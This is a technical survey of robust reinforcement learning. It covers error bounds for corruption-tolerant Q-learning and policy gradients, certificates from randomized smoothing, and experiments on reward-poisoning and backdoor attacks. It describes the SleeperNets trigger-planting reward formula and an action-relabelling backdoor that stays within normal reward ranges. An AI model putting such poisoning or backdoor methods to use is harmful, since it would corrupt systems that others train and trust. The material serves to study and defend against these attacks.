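### Why the error is of order √ε

Trimming removes genuine extreme rewards along with false ones, and the resulting error depends on how extreme the genuine rewards can be. For example, if a reward is σ/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is about σ, and the large values contribute σ√ε to its average. A learner that discards these values underestimates the average by σ√ε, but if it keeps them, an attacker can distort its estimate by inventing similar ones.

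Maity and Mitra turn this into a lower bound using an environment with one state and one action. With ε = 1% and σ = 1, there are two possible worlds. In the first, the true reward is 10 about once in 400 steps and otherwise 0, so it averages 0.025. In the second, the rare reward is −10, so the average is −0.025. The attacker hides the difference with the 1% of reports it controls. In the first world, it makes half of them −10, a quarter 10 and a quarter 0. In the second, it swaps the signs. In both worlds, the learner then sees 10 in 0.5% of reports, −10 in 0.5% and 0 in the rest. It cannot tell the worlds apart however much data it collects, so any estimate is off by at least 0.025 in one of them. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the error in the Q-value is ten times as large.

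The learner still picks the best action in a state, and so loses no reward there, if that action's true Q-value exceeds the next best by more than twice the error in its estimates. But if the example had a second action that always gave a reward of 0, the learner would have to guess which action was better, and would lose reward in at least one of the worlds.

The error can be smaller than order √ε if the learner knows more about the rewards. If honest rewards lie in a known range, the learner can clip every report to that range, and a share ε of false reports then shifts the average by at most ε times the width of the range. For noise with thin tails, such as a bell curve, *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)). For ε = 1% and σ = 1, that is about 0.02, compared with 0.1 for √ε. The same paper proves that √ε is the best possible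 order when the variance is only known to be finite.

### Keeping bad estimates out of the table

The trimmed mean is accurate with high probability, but it can fail, particularly when the learner has few reports. A single failure could put an enormous number in the Q-table, and later updates would spread it to other states. As a second safeguard, the algorithm therefore replaces any estimate whose absolute value exceeds a threshold with 0.

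The threshold starts at zero, so the learner ignores all rewards until it has probably visited every state and action often enough. After that, the threshold is

r + Kσ(√(4 ln(8/δ₁)/(3vt)) + √ε),

where r is the larger of σ and a known limit on the average rewards, K is a constant, δ₁ is the chance of failure allowed for each estimate, t is the number of steps so far, and v is the share of steps the learner spends on its least-visited pair of state and action. The term containing t is the error that chance could still cause, so the threshold shrinks as data accumulates.

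In an example with 40 pairs visited equally often, average rewards of at most 1, σ = 1, ε = 1%, a run of a million steps and a 1% chance of overall failure, the learner ignores rewards for the first 55,000 or so steps. The threshold starts at about 26 and falls to about 14 by the end. These values are high relative to the average rewards because K is about 100 in the proof. With high probability, the threshold never rejects an estimate after the initial period. It is there to keep the table bounded in the rare cases where the trimmed mean fails.

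If the learner doesn't know σ or the limit on average rewards, it can replace both with a power of the step number t, such as t⁵, which exceeds 1,000 by the fourth step. The threshold then grows with t, so a rare failure can do far more damage, and the usual inequality for sums of random errors gives a useless bound. Maity and Mitra instead use a 1987 inequality by Shamir and Spencer for processes whose steps are nearly always small but occasionally huge, and their final bound is almost the same as when both values are known.

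After n steps, the largest error in the Q-table is of order

σ/(v^1.5 × (1 − γ)^2.5 × √n) + σ√ε/(v(1 − γ)),

leaving out constants and logarithms, and taking σ to be at least as large as the average rewards. Only the first term shrinks with more data.

### Rarely visited states and correlated data

The v in the first term makes sense, because a learner that visits a pair once every 40 steps needs 40 steps to get each new report. Its presence in the second term is harder to justify. The coin flips don't depend on where the learner is, so a rare pair has the same share of false reports as a common one, and the lower bound contains no v. The factor seems to come from the proof, which counts an error for an entry at every step even though the entry changes only when the learner visits its pair.

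A July 2026 paper by Maity and Mitra removes the factor, giving the best bound known for this problem. The learner collects a long batch of data, computes one trimmed mean for each pair, and then updates the whole table at once, instead of updating it at every step. For 40 equally visited pairs, γ = 0.9, and ε = 1%, the remaining error falls from 40 to 1, leaving out constants. The reduction matters because no Q-value here can exceed 10. However, the constant of about 100 still applies, so the proof gives a useful guarantee only for ε below about 0.01%. The guarantee also requires about 24 million steps, during which the learner updates its table only about 340 times.

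These bounds assume at first that each step's state is drawn independently. In practice, the next state depends on the current one, so a hundred consecutive reports may contain much less information than a hundred independent ones. The ICML paper therefore uses only every τ-th step. The gap τ is a multiple of the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the state barely depends on the starting state. For a million steps and a 1% chance of failure, the multiple is 28, so with a mixing time of 10 the learner keeps one step in 280. The proof shows that, with high probability, the remaining data is identical to an independent sample. The first term of the bound grows by a factor of √τ, or about 17 in this example, and the second doesn't change.

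*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) studies the simpler problem of evaluating one fixed policy. It analyses a different estimator, the median of means, directly on correlated data. This estimator splits the reports into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages.

### Who chooses which rewards are false

Choosing the false reports by coin flip severely restricts the attacker. To hide the 20 from a learner that mostly goes left, the attacker had to falsify every reward from square 3, which made up fewer than 0.1% of all rewards. If a coin with ε = 1% picks the false reports, 99% of the reports from square 3 remain unaltered and the trimmed mean still reveals the 20.

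According to *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025), recent work in statistics commonly assumes a stronger adversary who sees the whole sample and then picks which points to replace. The trimmed mean can withstand this adversary too, if the limit on false data applies to each sample separately. An attacker who may falsify 1% of the reports in a whole run can falsify every report from a state-action pair that the learner visits 1% of the time. Maity and Mitra (2024) let the attacker choose when to strike, but their learner received a new report for every state-action pair in every round, so no pair could have more than a share ε of false reports.

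### False next states

The ICML paper assumes that the learner always sees the true next state. The July 2026 paper also lets the attacker falsify that observation with a fixed probability ε. To update an entry, the learner uses the highest Q-value in the reported next state. The threshold on rewards keeps all Q-values within a known range, so false states can shift the average by at most ε times the width of that range. The remaining error is of order ε/(1 − γ)² for false states, compared with √ε/(1 − γ) for false rewards. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 1%, both expressions equal 1. At γ = 0.99 and the same ε, they equal 100 for false states and 10 for false rewards, so false states can be more harmful despite the better dependence on ε.

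This theorem covers only independent samples and environments small enough to represent in a table. Maity and Mitra expect it to extend to data from a single run, but their model fits that setting poorly. The learner sees its current state correctly at each step, so it would discover a false report about the next state one step later. The attacker also can't change the learner's actual state.

### Policy gradients with corrupted episodes

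*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) allows a much stronger attacker. The attacker sees everything the learner does, chooses up to a share ε of the episodes, and can replace any reward or next state in them.

Their learner uses natural policy gradient, which adjusts a policy directly instead of maintaining a table of optimal Q-values. In each round it plays a batch of episodes with its current policy and fits a linear model that predicts the policy's Q-values from features. It then shifts probability towards actions with higher predicted Q-values. An attacker can corrupt a few batches completely or a small part of each one, but the average corrupted share across all batches can't exceed ε.

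The ordinary method already has some protection if false rewards must lie between 0 and 1. A share ε of such false data adds only about ε to the squared error of the predictions, so the predictions are off by about √ε, and the final policy falls short of the best one by an amount of that order. The other factors in the bound are large, though. For a small table with four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is below 10, the highest possible value, only if ε is under about 0.025%, even with an ideal distribution of starting states and constant factors ignored.

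If false rewards can be any size, the learner filters its data before fitting the model. It uses an existing method called SEVER, which works as follows:

1. Fit the model to all the data.
2. For each data point, compute the gradient of its squared error, which shows how strongly and in which direction the point pulls on the model's weights.
3. Find the direction in which these pulls vary most, and score each point by the square of its pull in that direction, measured from the average.
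4. If the average score is suspiciously high, draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, discard the points above it, and start again.

False data can move the model far only if it pulls hard in a common direction, which makes it stand out. False data with a weaker pull may survive the filter but does less damage. After filtering, the squared error is of order √ε, so the policy's shortfall is of order ε^(1/4). Unlike the robust Q-learner, this learner doesn't need ε as an input.

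Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below ε/(2(1 − γ)), but they leave open the wide gap between ε and ε^(1/4). For rewards with only finite variance, the two-worlds example suggests the true limit is at least of order √ε, which would narrow that gap.

The table shows how slowly these rates improve as the share of false data falls, ignoring all other factors.

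| Share of false data | ε | √ε | ε^(1/4) | ε^(1/7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The last column shows the effect of having to explore. The √ε and ε^(1/4) guarantees assume that the learner can start episodes from a distribution that covers the states a good policy would visit. In the three-square example, the learner would start in square 3 reasonably often instead of having to find it. For a learner that explores by itself, knows ε and faces bounded false rewards, Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall of order d²ε^(1/7). With ten features and γ = 0.9, this bound is below the maximum shortfall of 10 only if fewer than one episode in ten million is false.

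The robust Q-learner avoids the same difficulty by collecting its data with a fixed policy that tries every action in every state. It therefore keeps taking bad actions throughout training, and none of these theorems bounds the reward it loses while it learns.

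## Certificates for a trained policy whose observations are disturbed

A certificate is the minimum reward guaranteed to a trained policy when an attacker disturbs its observations. It comes from test runs of that one policy, unlike a regret bound, which follows from the learner's algorithm before anyone runs it.

### Adding noise to protect a classifier

Randomised smoothing comes from image classification, where tiny changes to an image can make a neural network give the wrong answer. It adds separate random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small disturbance to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often the network gives each answer, however erratic the network is.

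Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the noise scale, and the network answers "cat" on 95% of the noisy copies. In the worst case, the other 5% all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction in which the attacker pushes the image. That boundary is 1.645σ away, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. If the attacker pushes the image by σ/2, a distance of 1.145σ remains, and the network still answers "cat" on 87% of the copies. After a push of σ, 0.645σ remains and the share is 74%. In general, a share p falls to no less than

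Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its mean. B is the size of the disturbance, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. In the example, "cat" remains the most common answer as long as B is below 1.645σ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee of this kind for Gaussian noise. Their classifier provably labels 49% of ImageNet test images correctly under any disturbance with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, to find which arrangement of errors a given shift makes worst. For two Gaussians of the same shape, that arrangement has a flat boundary.

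### Why the proof fails for a sequence

A policy can add noise to each observation in the same way, but the classifier proof doesn't cover an attacker that reacts to earlier noise. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step episode. Suppose the squared sizes of the attacker's two disturbances can sum to at most 1. If the attacker pushes the first observation by 0.6, it can push the second by up to 0.8, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Before choosing the direction of the second push, it sees the policy's first action and learns something about the noise in the first observation, so it can push up after one action and down after another.

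The two noisy observations now jointly follow a mixture of distributions instead of a single shifted Gaussian, so the flat boundary may not be the worst case. The first disturbance can also change the policy's action, and therefore the state it observes next.

### The adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma

Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula still holds if B is the ℓ2 norm of all the disturbances in the episode and p is the probability that the noisy policy succeeds without an attack. Success can mean any outcome, such as a total reward above a chosen level. The attacker may, for example, disturb one observation by B, or each of 100 observations by B/10.

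The dynamics drop out of the proof. It compares how likely a complete record of an episode is with and without the attacker. Given the same history and the same noisy observation, the policy and the environment respond in the same way whether or not the attacker contributed to that observation. Their probabilities therefore cancel, and only the bell curves remain. The rest of the proof simplifies the attacker without making the worst case any milder:

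1. An attacker who picks its pushes at random does no more harm than one who always makes the most harmful of those picks.
2. An attacker with part of B left over can add it to its last push.
3. The noise is the same in every direction, so only the size of the last push matters, and the attacker may as well always make it in the same direction. Its size is whatever the earlier pushes left over, so it no longer depends on the noise in the step before.
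4. The last two pushes now amount to one fixed shift. Again only their combined size matters, so the attacker can move all of it to the earlier step.

Repeating this step back to the start of the episode leaves a single push of size B on the first observation, which is the same problem as in the classifier case. Adapting may help an attacker in a particular game, but it can't lower the policy's success rate below the minimum in the formula. The table gives that minimum for three policies.

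| Success rate with noise, no attack | B = σ/2 | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% |
| 95% | 87% | 74% | 36% |
| 80% | 63% | 44% | 12% |

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes a similar approach based on differential privacy, the theory of how much a noisy output reveals about its input. This approach also lets each step depend on the results of earlier ones, as long as the squares of the amounts revealed total no more than a limit fixed in advance.

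To certify an average reward, the tester applies the formula to every possible total. Suppose a policy earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, up to 200 steps. With noise, it reaches 100 steps with probability 0.99 and 200 with probability 0.95. When B = σ, these probabilities are at least 0.91 and 0.74, so the policy's average reward is at least 100 × 0.91 + 100 × 0.74 = 165.

The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions about the environment. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a one-step game in which the policy wins if one number in its noisy observation is below a threshold, and the attacker pushes that number up by B. In longer games, the bound can be far too pessimistic because it allows for a single early push that ruins the rest of the game. But in Pong, a push mostly affects the current point. For a full game to 21 points, the certified minimum was no better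 than what an undefended policy scored under an actual attack.

### Certifying each action or the total reward

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify both individual actions and total rewards. Their attacker may disturb every observation by up to a fixed size b. To certify an action, they average the network's Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and choose the action with the highest average. That choice can't change if b is less than

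(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)),

where q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. This distance is the certified radius of the state. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.5, the radius is 0.64σ. If they are 0.70 and 0.69, it is only 0.014σ. More noise raises σ but also blurs the difference between the actions, so the radius eventually shrinks.

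A small radius may be harmless, since two actions often have similar Q-values when the choice between them hardly matters. In the three-square example, either move from square 3 earns 20, so an attacker who changes the last move does no harm. A certificate for every action would fail there, even though the total reward is safe.

For environments without randomness, Wu and colleagues therefore search every path the attacker could cause. In each state, the radii show which actions a disturbance of size b could produce. The search follows all of these actions and returns the lowest total reward of any path. If a policy that always goes right is vulnerable only in square 3, the certified total is still 22. If it is also vulnerable in square 2, the attacker can send it back to square 1, and the minimum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The number of paths can become very large, since 20 steps with two possible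 actions each give about a million.

*CROP* also certifies total reward by adding noise to the whole episode, as Kumar and colleagues do. Disturbances of size b in each of H steps have a total size of b√H, so the guarantee weakens as episodes get longer. With b = σ/10 and 100 steps, the total is σ, and the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the reward without an attack. With 400 steps, the guarantee drops to the 2nd percentile. A simpler bound on the average reward is much looser. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, it guarantees only 15% success at a total disturbance of σ, compared with 74% from the formula of Kumar and colleagues. The proofs in *CROP* treat the disturbances as fixed before the policy draws its noise, but the adaptive lemma extends the percentile bound to attackers who watch the policy first.

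### Certified performance in games

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), driving a car out of a valley (Mountain Car), and the Atari games Freeway and Pong, with Pong cut to a single point. They trained the policies with noise and ran each one for 10,000 episodes. In Cartpole and one-point Pong, the certified minimum reward was higher than the reward that undefended policies earned under an attack that applied its disturbance only at the most important moments. Under attack, the noisy policies earned much more than their certified minimums, though perhaps only because the attack on them was weak.

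Wu and colleagues certified policies from nine training methods in Freeway, Pong, Cartpole and a driving simulator. Freeway policies tolerated a noise scale up to 1.0, whereas the suitable range in Pong was 0.01 to 0.03. In Pong, the search gave a non-zero minimum only when the noise and disturbances were small. The most certifiable training method also differed between the two games. Some methods earned the same reward under attack but had very different certificates, so either the attack missed a weakness or some certificates were loose.

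### Training for a better certificate

Simply adding noise to an existing policy often works badly. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) found that earlier smoothed versions of policies trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, earned less reward than the originals without an attack and only slightly more under attack. The paper's own training methods also raised the certified minimum reward.

In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train a policy to have a large certified radius. Their method, CAMP, penalises the network when the Q-values of its best two actions are too close. Adding this penalty directly to Q-learning inflated the Q-values and made training unstable, so they train a second network without the penalty. The main network learns to imitate the second network's actions while widening the gap between its own top two Q-values.

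CAMP improved the certificates in all the environments tested. The largest gain was in a version of Cartpole where the policy receives five frames at a time. There, at a noise scale of 0.4, the certified reward doubled for total disturbances between 0.2 and 1.0. Gains were smaller in Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist, where the observations are images. CAMP handles only discrete actions, and it roughly doubled the training time in every environment except Bank Heist. It also left some states unprotected. In 10,000 games of Cartpole, the smallest gap between the top two Q-values rose from 0 to at most 0.0002, so the better certificates probably come from wider gaps in ordinary states.

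The newest certificates cover more than the average reward. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes the lowest average reward over all distributions of episodes that are close enough to the undisturbed one, which is a convex optimisation problem. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend this to a score that penalises variable rewards:

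(1/β) log E[exp(β × total reward)] ≈ average + (β/2) × variance,

where β is negative. They assume that the attacker disturbs only the first observation. This sounds restrictive, but the adaptive lemma shows that spreading the same total disturbance over an episode can't make the worst case any worse.

Their main finding is that moderate risk aversion during training raises the certified minimum, even for the plain average reward. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, certificates improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and worsened at −0.8. A machine-repair task suggests that this is because a cautious policy repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so a slightly wrong reading no longer changes the decision when the machine is badly worn. An overly cautious policy loses reward by making unnecessary repairs.

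Li and colleagues call this the first attempt to improve certificates as well as compute them, but CAMP did so in 2025. Li and colleagues' results for large disturbances in Lunar Lander are not very informative. The largest disturbance they considered was 1, which is 20 times the noise scale of 0.05, and at that size the formula reduces any realistic success rate to practically zero. The results for the repair task are more informative because its noise scale is 0.5.

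### What a certificate costs and leaves out

A smoothed policy has to act on noisy observations even when no one is attacking. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing with a noise scale of 0.10 reduced the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every policy tested. The paper therefore deploys the policy without noise and uses the certificate only to check how smooth the policy is, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the deployed policy.

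Certificates also require many test runs without attacks, from which the tester estimates the policy's success rate. If a policy succeeds in all of 100 runs, the tester can be 95% confident that its true rate is above 97%, which certifies success more than half the time for disturbances up to 1.9σ. With 10,000 perfect runs the limit is 3.4σ, and with a million it is 4.5σ. At the speeds Kumar and colleagues report, 10,000 runs take about an hour for one-point Pong and nearly four hours for Freeway.

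The certificates cover only small disturbances. Wang and colleagues used noise scales of up to 0.1 in the Atari games, with pixel values between 0 and 1. With a total disturbance of 0.1, an attacker can change about 650 pixel values by one grey level out of 255. The policy sees about 700,000 pixel values during one point of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps. Under the formula, even this disturbance could lower the success rate from 95% to 74%.

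A certificate also doesn't protect against attacks during training. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) describes smoothing as a defence against attacks on a finished model. Covering backdoors, which an attacker plants through the training data, requires combining guarantees for the separate parts of the process. In the three-square example, if an attacker hides the reward of 20 during training, the resulting policy always goes left. It ignores its observations, so its certificate guarantees a reward of 6 under disturbances of any strength.

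## Experiments on simulated agents

Most theorems about false data assume that the learner uses a table, a linear model or some other class of functions that it can search reliably. Practical systems usually rely on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network picks the actions or estimates their Q-values. No comparable regret bound covers these learners, so researchers test them by attacking them in simulations, mostly video games and robot models.

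### Choosing which updates to poison

Sun and colleagues designed VA2C-P, an attack on policy gradient learners, which directly adjust their policy after each batch of episodes. The attacker intercepts each batch before the learner uses it and can alter the recorded states, actions or rewards. It can alter only a limited number of batches, each by a limited amount. The attacker starts with no knowledge of the environment and can't practise in it.

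Because later batches don't exist yet, the attacker only tries to make the learner's next policy as bad as possible. To predict that policy, it keeps a copy of the learner. It copies the learner's network directly if it can read it. Otherwise, it trains its own network on the same data the learner receives, including any altered data, which still requires knowing the learning algorithm. In both cases, the attacker can calculate the policy the learner would have after a clean batch and after an altered one.

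The attacker also has to judge policies by their long-term reward without knowing the dynamics, so it trains a second network, the adversarial critic, to predict future rewards from the true data it intercepts. The learner often has a similar network, but trains it on the falsified data. To evaluate an untried policy, the attacker reweights the actions in the batch, so that an action the new policy would take twice as often gets twice the weight.

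Some batches are more worth attacking than others. Sun and colleagues define the stability radius of an update as the smallest change to the batch that moves the resulting policy by more than a chosen distance δ in at least one state. A change smaller than the radius can lower the policy's value by at most an amount of order

δ²γ/(1 − γ)² × the largest advantage,

where an action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average choice. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of the advantage is about 1.

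The attacker estimates how vulnerable each update is by working out its best alteration to the batch and measuring how far that would move the policy. For example, if it may still alter 20 of the remaining 100 batches, it attacks when this movement is among the largest 20% so far.

A defender could use the stability radius as a guarantee for a single update, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. The size of any damaging change an attacker finds is an upper bound on the radius, but a failed attack doesn't establish a lower bound, because a better search might succeed.

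### Random lies and borrowed attacks

Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P on four policy gradient algorithms (vanilla policy gradient, A2C, ACKTR and PPO) in five environments: Cartpole, Lunar Lander and three simulated robots that learn to hop, walk or run. They compared it with no attack, an attacker who changed the rewards of randomly chosen batches in a random direction, and a version of VA2C-P that chose its batches at random. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

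VA2C-P lowered the learner's reward more than random falsification did. It also beat a version that attacked at random times in almost every case, so choosing vulnerable updates to attack helps. The attack was weaker when the attacker couldn't read the learner's network, but it still worked. An attacker who could switch between falsifying states, actions and rewards from batch to batch did much better than one limited to one of them.

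Random falsification had little effect in many cases and sometimes improved the learner. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty of the environment. Like the false bonus in the three-square example, it can push a stuck learner towards a better route. Random falsification is therefore a poor test of robustness, because it can work as extra exploration.

The fast gradient sign method, an attack on image classifiers, shifts every number in an input slightly, in whichever direction favours the answer the attacker wants. Earlier researchers had used it successfully against deep Q-learning by altering the observed state until the network preferred the target action. When Sun and colleagues tried it in Cartpole and Lunar Lander, with "always go right" as the target policy, it failed in most cases, even with much larger changes than VA2C-P needed.

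A deep Q-learner normally takes the action with the highest estimated value, so an attacker only needs to give the target action a tiny lead. A policy gradient learner usually picks its actions at random according to the network's probabilities. If the attacker raises the probability of the target action to 0.51, the learner does something else 49% of the time and takes the target action ten times in a row only about once in 840 attempts. The attack also leaves the rewards unchanged, so they give the learner no incentive to repeat the target action.

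### Corrupting rewards without knowing the learner

VA2C-P requires knowledge of the learning algorithm and access to whole batches. Xu, Zeng and Singh removed both requirements in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker knows only which states and actions exist, sees one step at a time and has too little memory to learn from what it sees.

The attacker invents a false reward function and sticks to it, so the learner in effect trains in a fixed environment with the wrong rewards. Xu and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

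- The random-time attack changes the reward by a fixed amount at randomly chosen steps.
- The action evasion attack picks one action at random in each state and penalises the learner for taking it.
- The action inducing attack also picks one action at random in each state, but penalises every other action.

The random-time attack provably fails if all policies produce episodes of the same length, because it changes every policy's expected total reward by the same amount. In Cartpole, longer episodes earn more reward, so a random bonus only strengthens the learner's incentive to keep the pole upright.

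Action evasion works well in a maze with walls, because the path to the exit includes a junction with only one correct turn. If the attacker happens to penalise that turn, the learner never gets out. In an open field, the learner can take a route that avoids the penalised moves, so the action inducing attack does more damage by teaching it to wander. With only two actions, the attacks are equivalent, since penalising left is the same as inducing right. In the three-square example, a large enough penalty keeps the learner away from square 3 in three cases out of four. It fails only if the attacker happens to penalise left in both of the first two squares.

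Both attacks need few false rewards because the learner soon avoids the penalised actions, as it does in the provable attacks. The proof assumes that the learner reliably finds a nearly optimal policy and seldom strays from it. Theorists have not established this for learners that use neural networks.

Xu and colleagues tested two versions of deep Q-learning in Cartpole, Lunar Lander, Mountain Car and Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing upwards, and four other algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on four simulated robots. The attacker could falsify between 0.5% and 20% of the steps, and the total change in an episode had to be smaller than the difference between the best and worst possible episodes. They repeated each experiment ten times. They scored each attack by the best policy the learner reached at any point in training, which is a strict standard because a single good policy counts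 against the attack.

The random-time attack usually left the learner performing about as well as it did without an attack. Action evasion and action inducing usually did serious damage, though neither was always more effective than the other. Small penalties had little effect and larger ones had a greater effect, but beyond some size, increasing them further made no difference. This agrees with the proofs that an attack needs a minimum change per reward. In Mountain Car, the learner soon stopped taking the penalised actions, as expected from the counting argument. The experiments by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues on low-cost attacks also mostly matched their theorem.

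The attacks failed in a few cases, such as against a deep Q-learner in Lunar Lander. Xu and colleagues suggest that this learner didn't meet their assumption. That would fit the theory, since a learner that often fails to find good policies may also fail to find the one the attacker has prepared for it.

### Hidden triggers

In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses the training data to plant a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of the screen. The policy behaves normally until the trigger appears, and then takes an action the attacker chose.

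Early attacks of this kind paid a fixed reward for taking the target action in the presence of the trigger and charged a fixed penalty for anything else. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, prove that no fixed amount works in every environment, because the future reward from another action can outweigh it. Their own attack adjusts the false reward to the situation. The attacker has broken into the computer that runs the training. It waits until an episode ends, adds the trigger to a few randomly chosen observations, and replaces the reward at those steps with

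(1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ × value of the next state.

Subtracting the next state's value from the reward cancels the effect of later rewards. Suppose the trigger appears at the start of an episode in the three-square example, the target action is left, and there is no discounting. The learner can still earn 21 after moving right and 4 after moving left. The attacker therefore reports a reward of 0 − 21 = −21 for right and 1 − 4 = −3 for left. With later rewards included, the totals are 0 for right and 1 for left, so left has the higher value. The attacker also corrects the reward one step earlier so that the false rewards don't affect the value of ordinary states.

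Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in the falsified environment always takes the target action when the trigger is present and acts optimally otherwise. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the value of every state. In practice, the attacker estimates these values from the finished episode, and a neural network is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

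The experiments used PPO in six environments, with three seeds each. The table shows how often the policy took the target action when the trigger was present. The other two attacks in the table, TrojDRL and BadRL, are earlier methods with fixed rewards. Rathbun and colleagues ran both without letting them change the learner's actions, and gave BadRL a hand-made trigger instead of an optimised one, so the table compares ways of falsifying rewards rather than the full strength of the older attacks.

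| Environment | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 100% | 57% | 0.2% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 100% | 87% | 71% |
| Trade BTC (trading bitcoin) | 100% | 98% | 39% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 73% | 44% |
| Breakout (Atari game) | 100% | 99.8% | 99% |
| Q*bert (Atari game) | 100% | 98% | 47% |

Without the trigger, policies poisoned by SleeperNets earned at least 96.5% as much reward as an unpoisoned policy. In Breakout, the attacker eventually needed to falsify only one observation in 100,000, because it stopped falsifying them whenever the trigger was already working every time.

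With only three runs per environment, three successes are compatible with an attack that works in as few as 37% of training runs, at the 95% confidence level. If the success rate is the same in all six environments, the 18 successes together raise that lower limit to about 85%. TrojDRL's high scores in the Atari games don't contradict the proof against fixed rewards, which shows only that attacks using them fail in some environments. Highway Merge may be closer to such an environment.

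Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that their false rewards can grow very large and that a victim might notice them. In the three-square example, true rewards lie between 1 and 20, so a learner that clips rewards to this range would record 1 instead of −21 and −3. Going right would then be worth 22 and going left 5, so the attack would fail.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by the same researchers, shows that such a cutoff stops their earlier attack in one example, and that a simple check for impossible rewards detects it without false alarms. In Q*bert, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards from −5 to 6, although the true range is 0 to 1.

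They then designed an attack whose false rewards stay within the normal range. After an episode, the attacker finds a step with a good outcome, adds the trigger to the observation and changes the recorded action to the target action. In the three-square example, the attacker would take an episode in which the learner went right and reached the 20, and record the first move as left. Left would then seem to lead to square 3 when the trigger is present, and the false rewards could be enough to make the learner choose left. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in several environments. This fits the proof by Rangi and colleagues that false actions can make up for limits on false rewards.

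### Training on corrupted data

A successful attack in a simulation proves that one learner is vulnerable in one environment, but a failed attack proves much less because another attack might have worked. Experiments on defences are therefore informative only if the attacks are strong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed a robust policy gradient method in 2021 with a proof only for a simplified setting. They tested it with neural networks against an attacker who flips the sign of the reward, which Xu and colleagues consider a weak enough attack to give a false sense of security.

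Maity and Mitra tested their corruption-tolerant tabular Q-learning in a small taxi game where the attacker sometimes replaces the reward of 20 for a successful trip with a large negative number. The recorded rewards can then be a misleading measure of performance, because they can look bad even while the learner is improving.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several types of defence, including adversarial training and detection. In adversarial training, the learner practises against an attacker that learns to lower the learner's reward. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that when an environment has few enough states to list, robust value iteration provably converges to the best policy under the worst attack on the transitions. With neural networks, the learner and attacker may settle on strategies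 that work only against each other.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies adversarial training to a learner that adapts to a new task by reading a record of its recent experience, without changing its network. The attacker corrupts a fixed share of the rewards in that record. Each training task has its own attacker, which trains alongside the learner and adapts to its current defence. The goal is an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

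*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) studies agents that learn first from stored data and then online. In one set of maze tasks, 20% of the stored data and 30% of the online data were corrupted. An earlier robust method, RIQL, reduces the influence of extreme values, but false transitions during the online phase still distorted its estimates and limited its improvement. This kind of corruption, which affects the dynamics, is also the hardest to handle in the theorems.

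### Searching for triggers before deployment

Someone who obtains a trained policy from a supplier can't repeat its training, but can look for hidden triggers. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for them in a simulator by trying sequences of opponent actions and extending those that lower the policy's reward most. The method needs no access to the policy's network.

The experiments consisted of 500 searches, each limited to 1,000 episodes, on policies for two running games and a simulated mobile phone network. The comparison method, PolicyCleanse, trains a second learner to provoke the policy. The table shows the average share of searches that found a working trigger.

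| Policy with a backdoor | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid runner | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Ant runner | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Phone network, trigger nearly always works | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
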